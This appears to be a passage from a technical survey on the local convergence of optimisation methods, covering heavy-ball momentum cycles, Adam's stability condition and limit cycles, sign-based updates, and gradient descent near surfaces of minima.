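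η < 2(1 − β)²/(M(1 + β)).

For β = 0.9, this bound is 361 times smaller than the local limit 2(1 + β)/M. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so larger steps may also work on a given loss.

### No constant parameters accelerate on the whole class

Goujaud and colleagues prove that no other choice of constant η and β improves on gradient descent by more than a constant factor for the whole class of losses with curvature between m and M. For any η and β, and any constant C above 50/3, the method either converges on some quadratic in the class at a factor no better than (κ − C)/(κ + C) per step, or cycles on some loss in the class. The number of steps must therefore grow in proportion to κ, as it does for gradient descent, rather than √κ.

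Their proof constructs the cycle first and the loss afterwards. Solving the heavy-ball update for the gradient gives

∇f(x(t)) = ((1 + β)x(t) − x(t+1) − βx(t−1))/η,

so any proposed cycle fixes the gradient at each of its points. It remains to ask whether a loss with curvature between m and M can have those gradients, and for finitely many points this comes down to a known list of inequalities. Goujaud and colleagues choose the corners of a regular polygon in the plane, visited in order. By symmetry the whole list reduces to a single quadratic inequality in η and β for each number of corners. When the inequality holds, they write down an explicit loss, made of quadratic pieces, on which heavy-ball circles the polygon forever. The polygons with three corners, four corners and so on together rule out all parameter pairs that would be fast on quadratics.

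The polygons also arise from other cycles. A cycle can start at any of its points, and averaging the points' inner products over all these starts gives a more symmetric cycle for the same η and β. For the three-point cycle of Lessard and colleagues, this gives an equilateral triangle.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Initialization Guarantees for the Heavy-Ball Method*, give a shorter proof with a smaller constant, which also shows where the acceleration goes. For κ of at least 24, they construct an attracting cycle on some loss in the class unless

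ηM < 12(1 − β).

A safe method with strong momentum must therefore take short steps. Now let r be the spectral radius. On a quadratic with curvature m, the earlier inequality requires (1 − r)(1 − β/r) ≤ ηm, which is less than 12(1 − β)/κ. Since β is at most r², this implies 1 − r < 12(1 + r)/κ, or

r > (κ − 12)/(κ + 12).

Momentum in effect lengthens the step by a factor of 1/(1 − β), but the safety condition cancels that factor. For κ = 10⁶, a convergence factor this slow requires at least about 576,000 steps for a millionfold reduction. Gradient descent needs about 6.9 million, and momentum with Polyak's parameters needs about 12,000 on a quadratic. A constant-factor gain over gradient descent is still possible, but the gap to the quadratic case widens as κ grows.

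The proof by Goujaud and colleagues uses polygons, which need two dimensions, so it left the one-variable case open. *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D* (Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues, 2026) settles that case by rotating the polygon through a suitable angle and projecting its corners onto a line. The heavy-ball update is linear in the points and gradients, so the projected points still satisfy it. On a line, the inequalities only require that between neighbouring points the gradient rises at a rate between m and M. A small rotation doesn't change the order of the projected corners, and the segments joining neighbours in that order have only two directions, so the requirement reduces to an interval of allowed angles. This interval is non-empty whenever heavy-ball can circle the polygon. Every pair of η and β that gives a polygon cycle in the plane therefore also gives a cycle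 in one variable, and the bound carries over with the same constant C.

Fotopoulos and colleagues checked their main arguments, including the construction of the one-variable cycles, in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The final step, from cycles to rates, relies on a theorem of Goujaud and colleagues that they did not formalise. They also find cycles at settings where no ordered polygon gives one. With κ = 1.25, β = 0.85 and ηM = 3.6, just inside the stability limit of 3.7, heavy-ball can visit the corners of a regular pentagon in the order of a five-pointed star. So heavy-ball can cycle instead of converging even on a loss whose curvature varies by only 25%, if the step is close to the limit.

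All these results concern constant parameters and the worst loss in the class, so heavy-ball need not be slow on a particular loss. Nesterov's method, by contrast, accelerates on the whole class.

### How close must heavy-ball start?

Bounds on curvature alone give no minimum size for the neighbourhood from which heavy-ball converges. Replacing f(x) by s²f(x/s) leaves the range of curvatures unchanged and scales every orbit by s. With s = 1/1000, heavy-ball on the loss of Lessard and colleagues has the same attracting cycle, but a thousand times closer to the minimum. The scaling does change how abruptly the curvature varies, so Liu and colleagues also assume that the Hessian is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance moved.

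They measure the distance of a state from (x*, 0) in position and velocity together, and ask for the largest radius within which every state converges, for every loss that satisfies the bounds m, M and L. For fixed m, M and η, with ηM < 4, this radius shrinks in proportion to 1 − β as β approaches 1:

c(1 − β)/L ≤ radius ≤ C(1 − β)/L,

where c and C depend on m, M and η but not on the number of parameters. For m = 1, M = 3.5, η = 1 and β of at least 0.9, they compute c = 1/40 and C = 10. Going from β = 0.9 to β = 0.99 thus cuts the guaranteed region to about a tenth of its radius. The radius of a single loss can be much larger, and on a quadratic it is infinite.

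The lower bound comes from an energy that combines the height of the loss, the squared velocity and a correction involving the product of velocity and gradient. On a quadratic loss, each step w lowers this energy by an amount proportional to (1 − β)‖w‖². A changing Hessian can add at most (L/12)‖w‖³, which is less than the decrease as long as ‖w‖ is below some constant times (1 − β)/L. The energy bounds the length of the next step, so an orbit that starts with little enough energy stays in the region where the energy falls, and converges. Simpler estimates like those given earlier lead to the same scaling, since 1 − ρ(J) is 1 − √β, or about half of 1 − β.

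The upper bound is the more surprising part, because it means that no better analysis can enlarge the region. Liu and colleagues again build a cycle. They start from a quadratic with β = 1, where the multipliers lie on the unit circle and the error oscillates without shrinking. If the curvature is 2(1 − cos θ)/η, the multipliers have angle θ, and the orbit

x(t) = R cos(tθ − φ)

solves the update for any amplitude R and starting angle φ. It closes after K steps when θ is a suitable fraction of a full turn, such as 2π/K.

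With β slightly below 1, the oscillation would die out on a quadratic. To cancel the friction, the loss must supply an extra gradient of about (1 − β)R/η at the points of the cycle. Those points are about R apart, so the curvature must vary by roughly (1 − β)/η over that distance. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most L, this is possible once R is about (1 − β)/(ηL). The closer β is to 1, the smaller the departure from a quadratic needed to sustain the cycle.

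With momentum, the iterates can converge to a cycle of three points. Let η = 1, write d for 1 − β, and suppose f′(x) is (3 − 1.5d)x plus a small correction, equal to −dR at 0 and dR/2 at both −R and R. If the current point is 0 and the previous one was −R, the next iterate is (1 − d)R + dR = R. The iterates then go to −R and back to 0. Liu and colleagues interpolate the correction smoothly between these points, keeping the Hessian's Lipschitz constant at most L, and get R = 9d/L. The correction is flat around each of the three points, so the curvature there is 3 − 1.5d and both multipliers have modulus √β. Nearby orbits therefore spiral into the cycle.

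Liu and colleagues ran heavy-ball with β = 0.95 on a loss of this kind, starting from a grid of 10,201 states around the minimum. Of these orbits, 7,558 went to the cycle and 2,643 to the minimum. For β from 0.9 to 0.999, the closest starting states that led to the cycle were 0.29R to 0.31R from the minimum, so their distance from it shrank roughly in proportion to 1 − β.

### Starting with gradient descent

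Gradient descent converges from every start on these losses, so it can bring the iterate into the region where heavy-ball is guaranteed to converge. At zero velocity the energy is f(x) − f(x*), which is at most ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2m). A small enough gradient therefore guarantees that the point is in this region, and checking it doesn't require knowing where the minimum is. Liu and colleagues run gradient descent with step 1/M until the gradient is small enough, set the velocity to zero, and then switch to heavy-ball. With Polyak's parameters, each orbit then converges at the accelerated local rate. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Goujaud and colleagues, which concerns a method that uses the same parameters throughout.

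On the loss with the three-point cycle, heavy-ball with β = 0.95 ended in the cycle in 83 of 101 runs, each started at rest from a different position. With the warm-up, which took at most four steps of gradient descent, all 101 runs converged. Gradient descent alone was much faster, with a median of 15 gradient evaluations against 426, because strong momentum doesn't suit a loss with κ = 3.5.

A second set of losses, each exactly quadratic near its minimum, was more favourable to momentum. The table shows the number of gradient evaluations needed to reach the same accuracy from a single starting point, using Polyak's parameters after the switch.

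| Method | κ = 4 | κ = 16 | κ = 64 | κ = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent alone | 51 | 190 | 742 | 2953 |
| Warm-up and heavy-ball together | 36 | 115 | 484 | 2277 |
| Warm-up only | 8 | 66 | 399 | 2129 |
| Heavy-ball phase only | 28 | 49 | 85 | 148 |

The heavy-ball phase is short and its length grows roughly with √κ, but at κ = 256 gradient descent takes 93% of the work to reach the region where the guarantee holds, which removes most of the advantage of momentum. The switching test also requires the values of m, M and L, which are rarely known in practice. Liu and colleagues don't prove that the two phases together need fewer steps than gradient descent alone as κ grows, and they leave open how the radius behaves when η and β change together, as they do in Polyak's tuning.

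## Does the test apply to Adam and other adaptive methods?

The test applies to Adam, but most minima fail it with the usual settings. Very close to a minimum, Adam moves like the heavy-ball method with a step size ten million times larger than the one the user sets, and only extremely flat minima are stable with a step that large. Other minima are still fixed points, but they repel nearby iterates, and Adam oscillates around them at a small distance.

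### The Jacobian at a minimum

Bock and Weiß analyse Adam with exact gradients and, at first, without bias correction. In the state (m, s, x), the two averages update as before. With a plus sign marking new values, the parameters move to

x⁺ = x − ηm⁺/√(s⁺ + ε²),

whereas the original Adam divides by √s⁺ + ε. A square root has infinite slope at zero, which is the value of s at a fixed point, so the derivative of the original map with respect to s is not continuous there. The convergence theorem that Bock and Weiß use requires a continuous derivative, and moving ε inside the root provides one.

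Ostrowski's theorem also covers the original formula, because it requires a derivative only at the fixed point. Replacing 1/(√s + ε) by 1/ε changes the step by at most η|m|√s/ε², which near the fixed point is negligible compared with the distance of (m, s) from zero. Both versions therefore have the same Jacobian there. Writing √|s| for √s defines the map on a full ball around the fixed point and doesn't affect any orbit with a valid start, since s is never negative on such an orbit. Bock and Weiß instead treat the original as a perturbation of their version. The theorem they use requires a small perturbation, but their bound on it is η/ε times the error, and η/ε is 100,000 at the usual settings.

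At the fixed point (0, 0, x*), the Jacobian has these blocks:

| Rate of change of | with m | with s | with x |
|---|---|---|---|
| m⁺ | β₁I | 0 | (1 − β₁)H |
| s⁺ | 0 | β₂I | 0 |
| x⁺ | −(ηβ₁/ε)I | 0 | I − (η(1 − β₁)/ε)H |

The average s decouples from x and m in the linearisation because s⁺ depends on the square of the gradient, whose derivative is zero where the gradient is zero, and the derivative of x⁺ with respect to s is proportional to m⁺, which is also zero there. The middle block gives the multiplier β₂ once for each parameter.

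In the other blocks, Adam's preconditioner has become 1/ε in every coordinate, so it no longer adapts anything. The blocks contain only I and H, and an error along an eigenvector of H stays along it. For curvature λ this leaves a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (β₁, (1 − β₁)λ) and (−ηβ₁/ε, 1 − η(1 − β₁)λ/ε). Its determinant is β₁, and its eigenvalues are the roots of

z² − (1 + β₁ − η(1 − β₁)λ/ε)z + β₁.

This is the heavy-ball polynomial with momentum β₁ and step size η(1 − β₁)/ε. A minimum with positive curvatures is therefore attracting if

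(η/ε)(1 − β₁)λmax < 2(1 + β₁).

The decay rate β₂ does not appear in this condition. It is the Jacobian eigenvalue associated with s, so the spectral radius is at least β₂, which is usually 0.999. The parameters can converge faster, at the heavy-ball rate, because s affects them only by scaling m.

### The usual settings

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, who introduced Adam, suggested η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. With these values, the equivalent heavy-ball step is 10,000 and the condition becomes λmax < 0.00038. The minima of Hofmann's loss have curvature 2, so they repel Adam unless ε is above about 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, more than 5,000 times the suggested value.

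The linear approximation is also valid only where √s is small compared with ε. Starting from 1, s takes about 37,000 steps to decay to ε², even if every gradient is zero.

Bock and Weiß tested the condition on ½x² + 10 with η = 0.01, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, where the condition requires ε above 2.632 × 10⁻⁴. The error fell exponentially with ε = 0.01, but x kept jumping around the minimum with ε = 2.629 × 10⁻⁴, just below the limit. They also ran Adam on x⁴ + x³ over a grid of settings. Some settings that satisfied the condition failed to reach the minimum at x = −0.75 when started from x = −2. Nearly all of those succeeded from x = −0.750000001, as expected from a theorem that guarantees only local convergence.

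Many settings that violated the condition also counted as successes. Success required the last five iterates to lie within 0.01 of the minimum, and in one grid the step size was only 0.001, so a small persistent oscillation would have passed.

The same calculation works for RMSProp and AdaDelta. RMSProp, which is Adam without the average m, has multipliers β₂ and 1 − ηλ/ε, so it needs λmax < 2ε/η. With Adam's η and ε, this limit is 0.00002, one nineteenth of Adam's. AdaDelta multiplies the gradient by the ratio of two running averages, both with ε added. At a minimum the two ε's cancel, and the limit is 2/η, as for gradient descent. The original version of AdaDelta has η = 1, so its limit is 2. Bock and Weiß tested it on ½λx² and saw it converge for λ = 1.9 at every setting they tried. For λ = 2.1 it came close to the minimum but moved away again after about 200 steps.

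AdaGrad keeps a running sum s of squared gradients that never decays, so at a minimum of the loss every value of s gives a fixed state. This produces a multiplier of exactly 1, so the linear test is inconclusive.

### Bias correction as a disturbance that dies out

The full algorithm multiplies the t-th update by √(1 − β₂ᵗ)/(1 − β₁ᵗ). At the usual settings this factor is 0.32 at the first step, falls to 0.15 at step 12 and passes 0.99 only after about 3,900 steps. Because the factor changes with t, so does the Jacobian.

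As with the pair of alternating matrices, bounding each spectral radius would not prove convergence. Bock and Weiß explain that the norm in which a matrix shortens every vector depends on the matrix, and a sequence of matrices may have no such norm in common.

The bias-corrected maps approach a limit, the map without correction, and a norm chosen for the limit also serves for all late steps. Suppose that in this norm the limit map multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most L < 1. The correction changes the step by a fraction of at most some constant times γᵗ, where γ is the larger of β₁ and β₂. The step itself is at most proportional to the distance from the fixed point, since m and the gradient both vanish there. The error therefore satisfies

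‖e(t+1)‖ ≤ (L + Cγᵗ)‖e(t)‖

for some constant C. The first few factors may be larger than one, but only finitely many are, and after them the error shrinks geometrically. Their product, K say, is the most by which the error can grow at the beginning. An orbit that starts K times closer than the limit map alone would require therefore stays in the region where the estimate holds, and converges.

### Cycles on quadratic losses

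Belotto da Silva and Gazeau (2018), in *A general system of differential equations to model first order adaptive algorithms*, give an orbit of Adam that never converges. The loss is ½x², with β₁ = 0 and ε = 0, and the orbit starts at x = η/2 and s = (η/2)². The squared gradient equals s, so s stays constant and the gradient divided by √s is 1. The first step therefore moves x by η to −η/2, and the next returns it to η/2. In their run on x² + y² with η = 0.01, Adam ended up alternating between (0.005, 0.005) and (−0.005, −0.005), and the loss stopped falling after about 50 steps. A smaller η lowers this plateau but doesn't remove it, so they conclude that the step size has to decay.

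Bock and Weiß (2022), in *Non-Convergence and Limit Cycles in the Adam optimizer*, used computer algebra to find such cycles for β₁ > 0. The cycle can also be found by hand. Suppose that on ½λx² the parameter alternates between X and −X. The squared gradient is always λ²X², so s stays at that value. The average m must change sign at every step, and setting m⁺ = −m in its update gives |m| = λX(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁). Averaging thus weakens an alternating gradient, by a factor of 19 when β₁ = 0.9. Each step has length 2X, so

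η × (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) × λX/√(λ²X² + ε²) = 2X.

If ε = 0, the solution is X = η(1 − β₁)/(2(1 + β₁)), whatever the curvature. At the usual settings this is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. If ε > 0, the equation becomes

λ²X² = (ηλ(1 − β₁)/(2(1 + β₁)))² − ε²,

which has a positive solution exactly when (η/ε)(1 − β₁)λ > 2(1 + β₁). The cycle thus exists precisely when the minimum repels, and it shrinks to the minimum as the settings approach the limit. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, prove the corresponding result for the original denominator and for quadratics with curvature in a single direction. In their experiments, Bock and Weiß always saw the behaviour first change at this limit, but they had no proof of it.

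No settings avoid the cycle on every quadratic, but a global convergence theorem is still possible for quadratics that satisfy the condition. For RMSProp in one variable, it is easy to prove. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ/√(s⁺ + ε²), which always lies between −1 and 1 when λ < 2ε/η. The distance from the minimum therefore never grows, so s stays bounded and every orbit converges.

The cycle may attract or repel. With ε = 0, measuring x in units of η, m in units of ηλ and s in units of η²λ² removes η and λ from the equations, so the multipliers of the cycle depend only on β₁ and β₂. Bock and Weiß find that the cycle attracts when β₁ and β₂ are both small. With λ = 1, η = 0.5, β₁ = 0.2, β₂ = 0.5 and a tiny ε, an orbit that started 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ from the minimum settled into alternating between 1/6 and −1/6, as the formula predicts. At the usual β₁ and β₂, the two-point cycle also repels, and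 Bock and Weiß saw orbits on 5x² repeatedly approach the minimum and then leave it.

### What keeps Adam near the limit

To analyse an orbit that neither converges nor settles into a two-point cycle, Fong and Yang temporarily hold s fixed. Adam is then the heavy-ball method with curvature λ/(√s + ε), and it is stable if this curvature is below 2(1 + β₁)/(η(1 − β₁)), or 38/η for β₁ = 0.9. Setting s = 0 gives the fixed-point condition.

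While the ratio is below the limit, the error and the gradients shrink, so s decays and the ratio rises. Above the limit, the error grows, the larger gradients raise s, and the ratio falls. For a curvature of 1 and the usual settings, the two effects balance when √s is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is 2,600 times ε, so ε has little effect.

For β₁ = 0, on quadratics with a single curved direction, Fong and Yang prove that the ratio cannot stay a fixed amount below or above the limit forever, unless the orbit lands exactly on the minimum. With momentum, if β₂ > β₁², the ratio cannot stay below a cutoff that is about 99.5% of the limit at the usual settings. But some special orbits keep approaching the minimum while the ratio is above the limit, because of a particular misalignment between position and momentum. If β₂ ≤ β₁², β₁ ≥ √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 and ε = 0, there are cycles of period four on which the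 ratio is below the limit at every step. These orbits don't converge, even though the spectral radius with s held fixed is always below one.

A repelling minimum does not make Adam diverge on a quadratic. *Asymptotic stability properties and a priori bounds for Adam* (Dereich, Graeber and colleagues, 2025) proves that on quadratics with a diagonal Hessian, Adam and RMSProp stay bounded for every step size, provided that ε > 0 and β₂ > β₁². Gradient descent and momentum stay bounded only if ηλ does not exceed a limit.

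The condition β₂ > β₁² is what limits the length of a step. If m and s start at zero, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the two weighted sums of past gradients gives

|m|/√s ≤ (1 − β₁)/√((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂)).

At the usual settings the right side is about 7.3, so no parameter moves by more than 7.3η in one step, however steep the loss. A gradient descent step has no such cap because it is proportional to the gradient.

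### Minima without curvature

Adam can shrink the error by a constant factor per step near very flat minima, where gradient descent and momentum become progressively slower. *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies the loss xᵏ/k for even k ≥ 4, which has zero curvature at its minimum. The paper sets ε = 0 because a positive ε eventually outweighs √s and turns Adam into heavy-ball.

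With ε = 0 the step at (0, 0, 0) is 0/0, so there is no fixed state there to linearise. Bai and colleagues replace the two averages with the ratios

a = m/xᵏ⁻¹ and b = xᵏ⁻²/√s,

taken just after the averages have been updated. The first compares the average gradient with the current one, and the second compares the curvature with √s. In these variables a step multiplies x by 1 − ηab. The new system has a fixed point with x = 0 and positive a and b, and reaching it means that x shrinks by a constant factor r at each step.

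The value of r follows from the decay of s. As x shrinks, new squared gradients soon become negligible next to s, so each step simply multiplies s by β₂. For b to stay constant, xᵏ⁻² must shrink as fast as √s, which requires rᵏ⁻² = √β₂, or

r = β₂^(1/(2(k−2))).

The factor does not depend on the step size, because b adjusts to compensate for it. For k = 4 and β₂ = 0.91 the factor is 0.977, so x shrinks tenfold in about 98 steps. On the same loss, gradient descent with η = 1 took about 5,000 steps to reduce x from 0.1 to 0.01, and each further tenfold reduction takes 100 times longer than the last. At the usual β₂ = 0.999, Adam's factor is 0.99975 and a tenfold reduction takes about 9,200 steps. The argument fails for k = 2, because xᵏ⁻² is always 1 and cannot shrink with √s.

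The remaining conditions concern β₁. The gradient shrinks by rᵏ⁻¹ per step, and the average m has to forget old gradients faster than that, so the fixed point exists only if β₁ < rᵏ⁻¹. For stability, Bai and colleagues compute the Jacobian in the new variables. One multiplier is r itself, and the other two belong to a 2 × 2 block for a and b with determinant β₁/rᵏ. The fixed point is attracting if and only if β₁ < rᵏ, that is

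β₁ < β₂^(k/(2(k−2))),

together with a lower bound on β₁ that matters only for very small β₂ (below 0.0625 when k = 4). For k = 4 the main condition is simply β₁ < β₂. It becomes weaker as k grows and approaches β₁ < √β₂, so settings that work for k = 4 also work for flatter minima.

These inequalities divide the settings into three regions. Bai and colleagues ran an example from each on x⁴/4 with β₁ = 0.9 and η = 0.001:

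| β₂ | Where β₁ lies | What Adam does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | below β₂ | converges at the predicted factor, down to the precision of the computer |
| 0.895 | between β₂ and β₂^0.75 | converges at first, then the loss spikes |
| 0.8 | above β₂^0.75 | oscillates at about the loss of the point x = η/2 |

In the middle region the fixed point exists but repels, so an orbit can follow it for a while before leaving. When x starts to grow again, s takes several iterations to reflect the larger gradients, and until then the updates are far too large.

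The stability result is local. For RMSProp with k = 4, Bai and colleagues prove convergence at the same factor from every starting point where ηx²/√s < 1, provided β₂ is above the small bound mentioned earlier. They prove an analogous result for larger k. For Adam, they have only numerical evidence about the basin of attraction. They ran Adam over a grid of β₁ and β₂ from x = 1, with m and s set to the first gradient and its square, and it converged at roughly the grid points where the local conditions allow it.

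With a positive ε, this fast phase ends when √s falls to about ε, which happens near x = 5 × 10⁻⁵ on x⁴/4 with the usual settings. If a loss also has ordinary curvature in other directions, those directions can still produce the spikes and oscillations seen on quadratics. Bai and colleagues suppress these by lowering the step size.

### Updates that ignore the size of the gradient

Setting β₁, β₂ and ε to zero turns Adam into sign descent. Muon does something similar for whole weight matrices by replacing the averaged gradient matrix with an approximately orthogonal one, which brings all the nonzero singular values close to 1.

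An optimiser cannot be linearised at a minimum if its update direction D(g) depends only on the direction of the gradient g. Such a D satisfies D(cg) = D(g) for every c > 0. If D were continuous at zero, letting c shrink to zero would give D(g) = D(0) for every g, so the method would always move in the same direction. A useful D is therefore discontinuous at zero, so the update map has no Jacobian at a minimum and Ostrowski's theorem does not apply.

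Replacing the sign of g with g/(|g| + ε) smooths the jump, so the update has a Jacobian again. The slope at zero is 1/ε, and the multiplier is 1 − ηλ/ε, as for RMSProp. The largest curvature that still allows convergence is 2ε/η, which goes to zero with ε.

With a constant η, sign descent reaches a minimum only by landing on it exactly, as the earlier example on ½x² showed, because every step has length at least η until the gradient is zero. On that loss, if the starting point x is strictly between 0 and η, the iterates alternate between x and x − η. The two-step map is the identity there, so these cycles neither attract nor repel nearby points, and the final error depends on the starting point.

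## What if the minimum is not isolated, or has no curvature?

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the data in infinitely many ways, and the parameters that do so form a curve or surface of minima. The loss is constant along this set, so the curvature in directions along it is zero. Gradient descent has a multiplier of 1 in those directions, so the linear test cannot prove convergence.

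No point on such a surface can be attracting, because the neighbouring points on the surface are also fixed points, and an orbit that starts at one of them stays there. But nearby orbits may still converge to the surface, each to its own point.

### Why the minima form a surface

Suppose a network has n parameters and outputs one number for each of N examples, with N < n. Let F(x) be the list of its N errors, f(x) = ½‖F(x)‖² the loss, and G the N × n matrix of first derivatives of F. An exact fit solves N equations in n unknowns, which usually leaves n − N unknowns free. If the rows of G are linearly independent at an exact fit, the solutions near it form a smooth surface of dimension n − N.

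The Hessian H of f is GᵀG plus terms that contain the errors. At an exact fit these terms vanish and H = GᵀG, so Hv = 0 exactly when Gv = 0, which means that v is tangent to the surface. H therefore has n − N zero eigenvalues and N positive ones. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) verifies this structure for losses of this form. According to *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates*, Cooper proved that the global minima of wide networks with a smooth activation function form a surface of dimension n − N.

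Symmetries also produce surfaces of minima, even in small networks. Many networks use the function max(z, 0), called ReLU. Doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. *Convergence rates for the stochastic gradient descent method for non-convex objective functions* (Fehrman, Gess and Jentzen, 2019) gives this as a reason to expect surfaces of minima instead of isolated ones.

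### The loss ½(1 − xy)²

The simplest example is a network with two weights, x and y, that multiplies its input by both and should map 1 to 1. Its loss is the one Liang and Montúfar study, with target 1:

f(x, y) = ½(1 − xy)².

Write r = 1 − xy for the error. The gradient is −r(y, x), which is zero on the curve xy = 1 and at the saddle point (0, 0). On the curve, the Hessian has rows (y², 1) and (1, x²). It sends the tangent vector (x, −y) to zero and multiplies the perpendicular vector (y, x) by x² + y². The multipliers of gradient descent are therefore

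1 and 1 − η(x² + y²).

The second eigenvalue lies strictly between −1 and 1 when x² + y² < 2/η. On the curve, x² + y² is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where it equals 2, and it grows without limit along both arms. So the stable minima form one arc around each of these two points. The table gives the arc with positive x and y.

| η | Largest stable sharpness, 2/η | Stable arc |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | x from 0.224 to 4.467 |
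| 0.2 | 10 | x from 0.318 to 3.146 |
| 0.4 | 5 | x from 0.457 to 2.189 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | x from 0.707 to 1.414 |
| 1 | 2 | only x = 1, with multiplier −1 |
| above 1 | below 2 | none |

When η > 1, every minimum is repelling, and *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* proves that gradient descent then converges to a minimum from almost no starting point.

The starting point determines where on the arc an orbit ends. Under gradient flow, x² − y² stays constant, so the flow ends at the point of the curve where x² − y² has its starting value. *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks* (Chitour, Liao and Couillet, 2018) proves a matrix version for linear networks of any depth, showing that W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ stays constant for each pair of adjacent layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂.

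Gradient descent nearly conserves x² − y² too. Substituting the update shows that each step multiplies it by exactly 1 − η²r². Since r shrinks geometrically near the stable arc, the product of these factors converges and the orbit converges to a single point. From (2, 1), where x² − y² = 3, the flow converges to (1.817, 0.550). With η = 0.2, gradient descent passes through (1.8, 0.6) and (1.790, 0.571) and converges to (1.787, 0.560), where x² − y² is 2.88. The error r at the first four points is −1, −0.08, −0.0227 and −0.0067, and the ratio of successive errors approaches 0.299, the second multiplier at the limit.

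### The condition that repairs the theory

Let x* be a minimum, and suppose that the minima near it form a smooth surface. One half of the condition is automatic: the gradient is zero all along the surface, so its derivative in any tangent direction is zero too, and H sends every tangent vector to zero. The condition is the converse, that H sends no other vectors to zero:

the zero directions of H are exactly the directions tangent to the set of minima.

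Every direction perpendicular to the surface then has positive curvature. Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, call this the Morse–Bott property. Fehrman and colleagues state it as the condition that the rank of H equals n minus the dimension of the surface.

For a loss with continuous second derivatives, Rebjock and Boumal show that the property is equivalent near x* to three other conditions. The best known is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality,

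‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(x) − f(x*)) for some μ > 0,

which makes no mention of surfaces. If it holds near a minimum, the minima there automatically form a smooth surface with the Morse–Bott property. The other two conditions require the loss to grow at least quadratically, and the gradient at least linearly, with the distance from the set of minima. For ½(1 − xy)² the inequality is easy to check, because ‖∇f‖² is exactly 2(x² + y²)f. It holds near every minimum and fails only around the saddle at the origin.

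The property is harder to check for realistic models. Chitour and colleagues prove it for the critical points of linear networks with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on the data. *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves it for minima of a small model of attention, the operation central to current language models, but only where a certain function of the parameters is nonzero.

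### Why orbits converge to one point of the surface

Fehrman and colleagues measure the distance d from x to its nearest minimum p. The difference x − p is perpendicular to the surface, and the gradient at x is H(x − p) plus a remainder of size at most cd², with H taken at p. The error thus has no component in the flat directions, and a gradient step changes the distance to at most

qd + ηcd²,

where q is the largest value of |1 − ηλ| over the positive curvatures λ of the nearby minima. If η is below 2 divided by the largest of these curvatures, q is below 1. For small d the distance then shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

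The orbit must also stay in the region where the estimate holds, and not slide along the surface out of it. The gradient is at most proportional to d, so the step lengths also shrink geometrically and the total path is finite. An orbit that starts close enough to the surface therefore never leaves the neighbourhood, and it converges to a single minimum.

Fehrman and colleagues use steps proportional to t^(−ρ), with ρ between 0 and 1, so that the same geometry also works for random gradients. They bound the distance by exp(−ct^(1−ρ)) times its initial value, which is slower than linear convergence. With a constant step, the same inequality gives a linear rate.

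The flat directions do not affect this rate, so the condition number should include only the positive curvatures. *Structure and symmetry of the Gross-Pitaevskii ground-state manifold* (2026) confirms this for a preconditioned gradient method that finds the lowest-energy states of a quantum gas, where symmetries make these states form continuous families. The best constant step is again 2/(λmin + λmax), where λmin is the smallest positive curvature, and it gives the same convergence factor as on a quadratic loss.

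Movement along the surface is a smaller effect than movement towards it. *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold* (2026) finds that movement along the surface shrinks like the square of the error in the steepest direction and is proportional to the rate at which sharpness changes along the surface. For example, the factor 1 − η²r² pulls x² − y² towards zero, where the loss is flattest along the curve xy = 1.

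This drift can become large if the orbit starts near a minimum that is too sharp for the step size. For example, with η = 0.2 the sharpness limit is 10, but the minima near the starting point (4, 0.3) have sharpness about 16. The orbit goes to (3.99, 0.14), (4.00, 0.49), (3.90, −0.28), (3.79, 1.36), (2.65, −1.78) and (0.61, 1.26), and then converges to about (0.75, 1.33), where the sharpness is 2.3.

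Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, find the same kind of movement in linear networks with several parallel pathways whose outputs add up. When each of H pathways has L layers, a minimum that uses one pathway is sharper than one that divides the signal equally by a factor of H^(1−2/L), which is 1.87 for two pathways of 20 layers. Starting from small, slightly unequal weights, gradient flow puts the whole signal into one pathway, and gradient descent at first does the same. If the step size η is too large for the one-pathway minimum to be stable, gradient descent then oscillates and shifts signal to the other pathways until the sharpness has fallen to about 2/η.

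### Momentum on a surface of minima

For zero curvature, the heavy-ball polynomial is z² − (1 + β)z + β = (z − 1)(z − β), so each flat direction has multipliers 1 and β. The multiplier 1 corresponds to displacement along the surface, which persists because no force reverses it, and β corresponds to velocity along the surface, which friction shrinks by a factor of β at each step.

Kassing and Weissmann (2024), in *Polyak's Heavy Ball Method Achieves Accelerated Local Rate of Convergence*, base their proof on this split between directions along the surface and directions across it. They track only the last two positions across the surface and the velocity along it. Leaving out the position along the surface removes the multiplier 1. The remaining multipliers are β, which belongs to the velocity along the surface, and the usual pairs for the positive curvatures. Each pair has product β, so at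 least one of its multipliers has absolute value √β or more, which exceeds β. The velocity along the surface therefore never determines the convergence rate.

This works only if the terms that the linear approximation neglects are small compared with those it keeps, wherever the orbit is on the surface. Kassing and Weissmann prove that they are when f has four continuous derivatives and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality near x*. For every β between 0 and 1 and every η below 2(1 + β)/λmax, an orbit that starts close enough to x* converges to some minimum near x*. With Polyak's parameters, the convergence factor is the same as at an isolated minimum, with κ again computed from only the nonzero curvatures.

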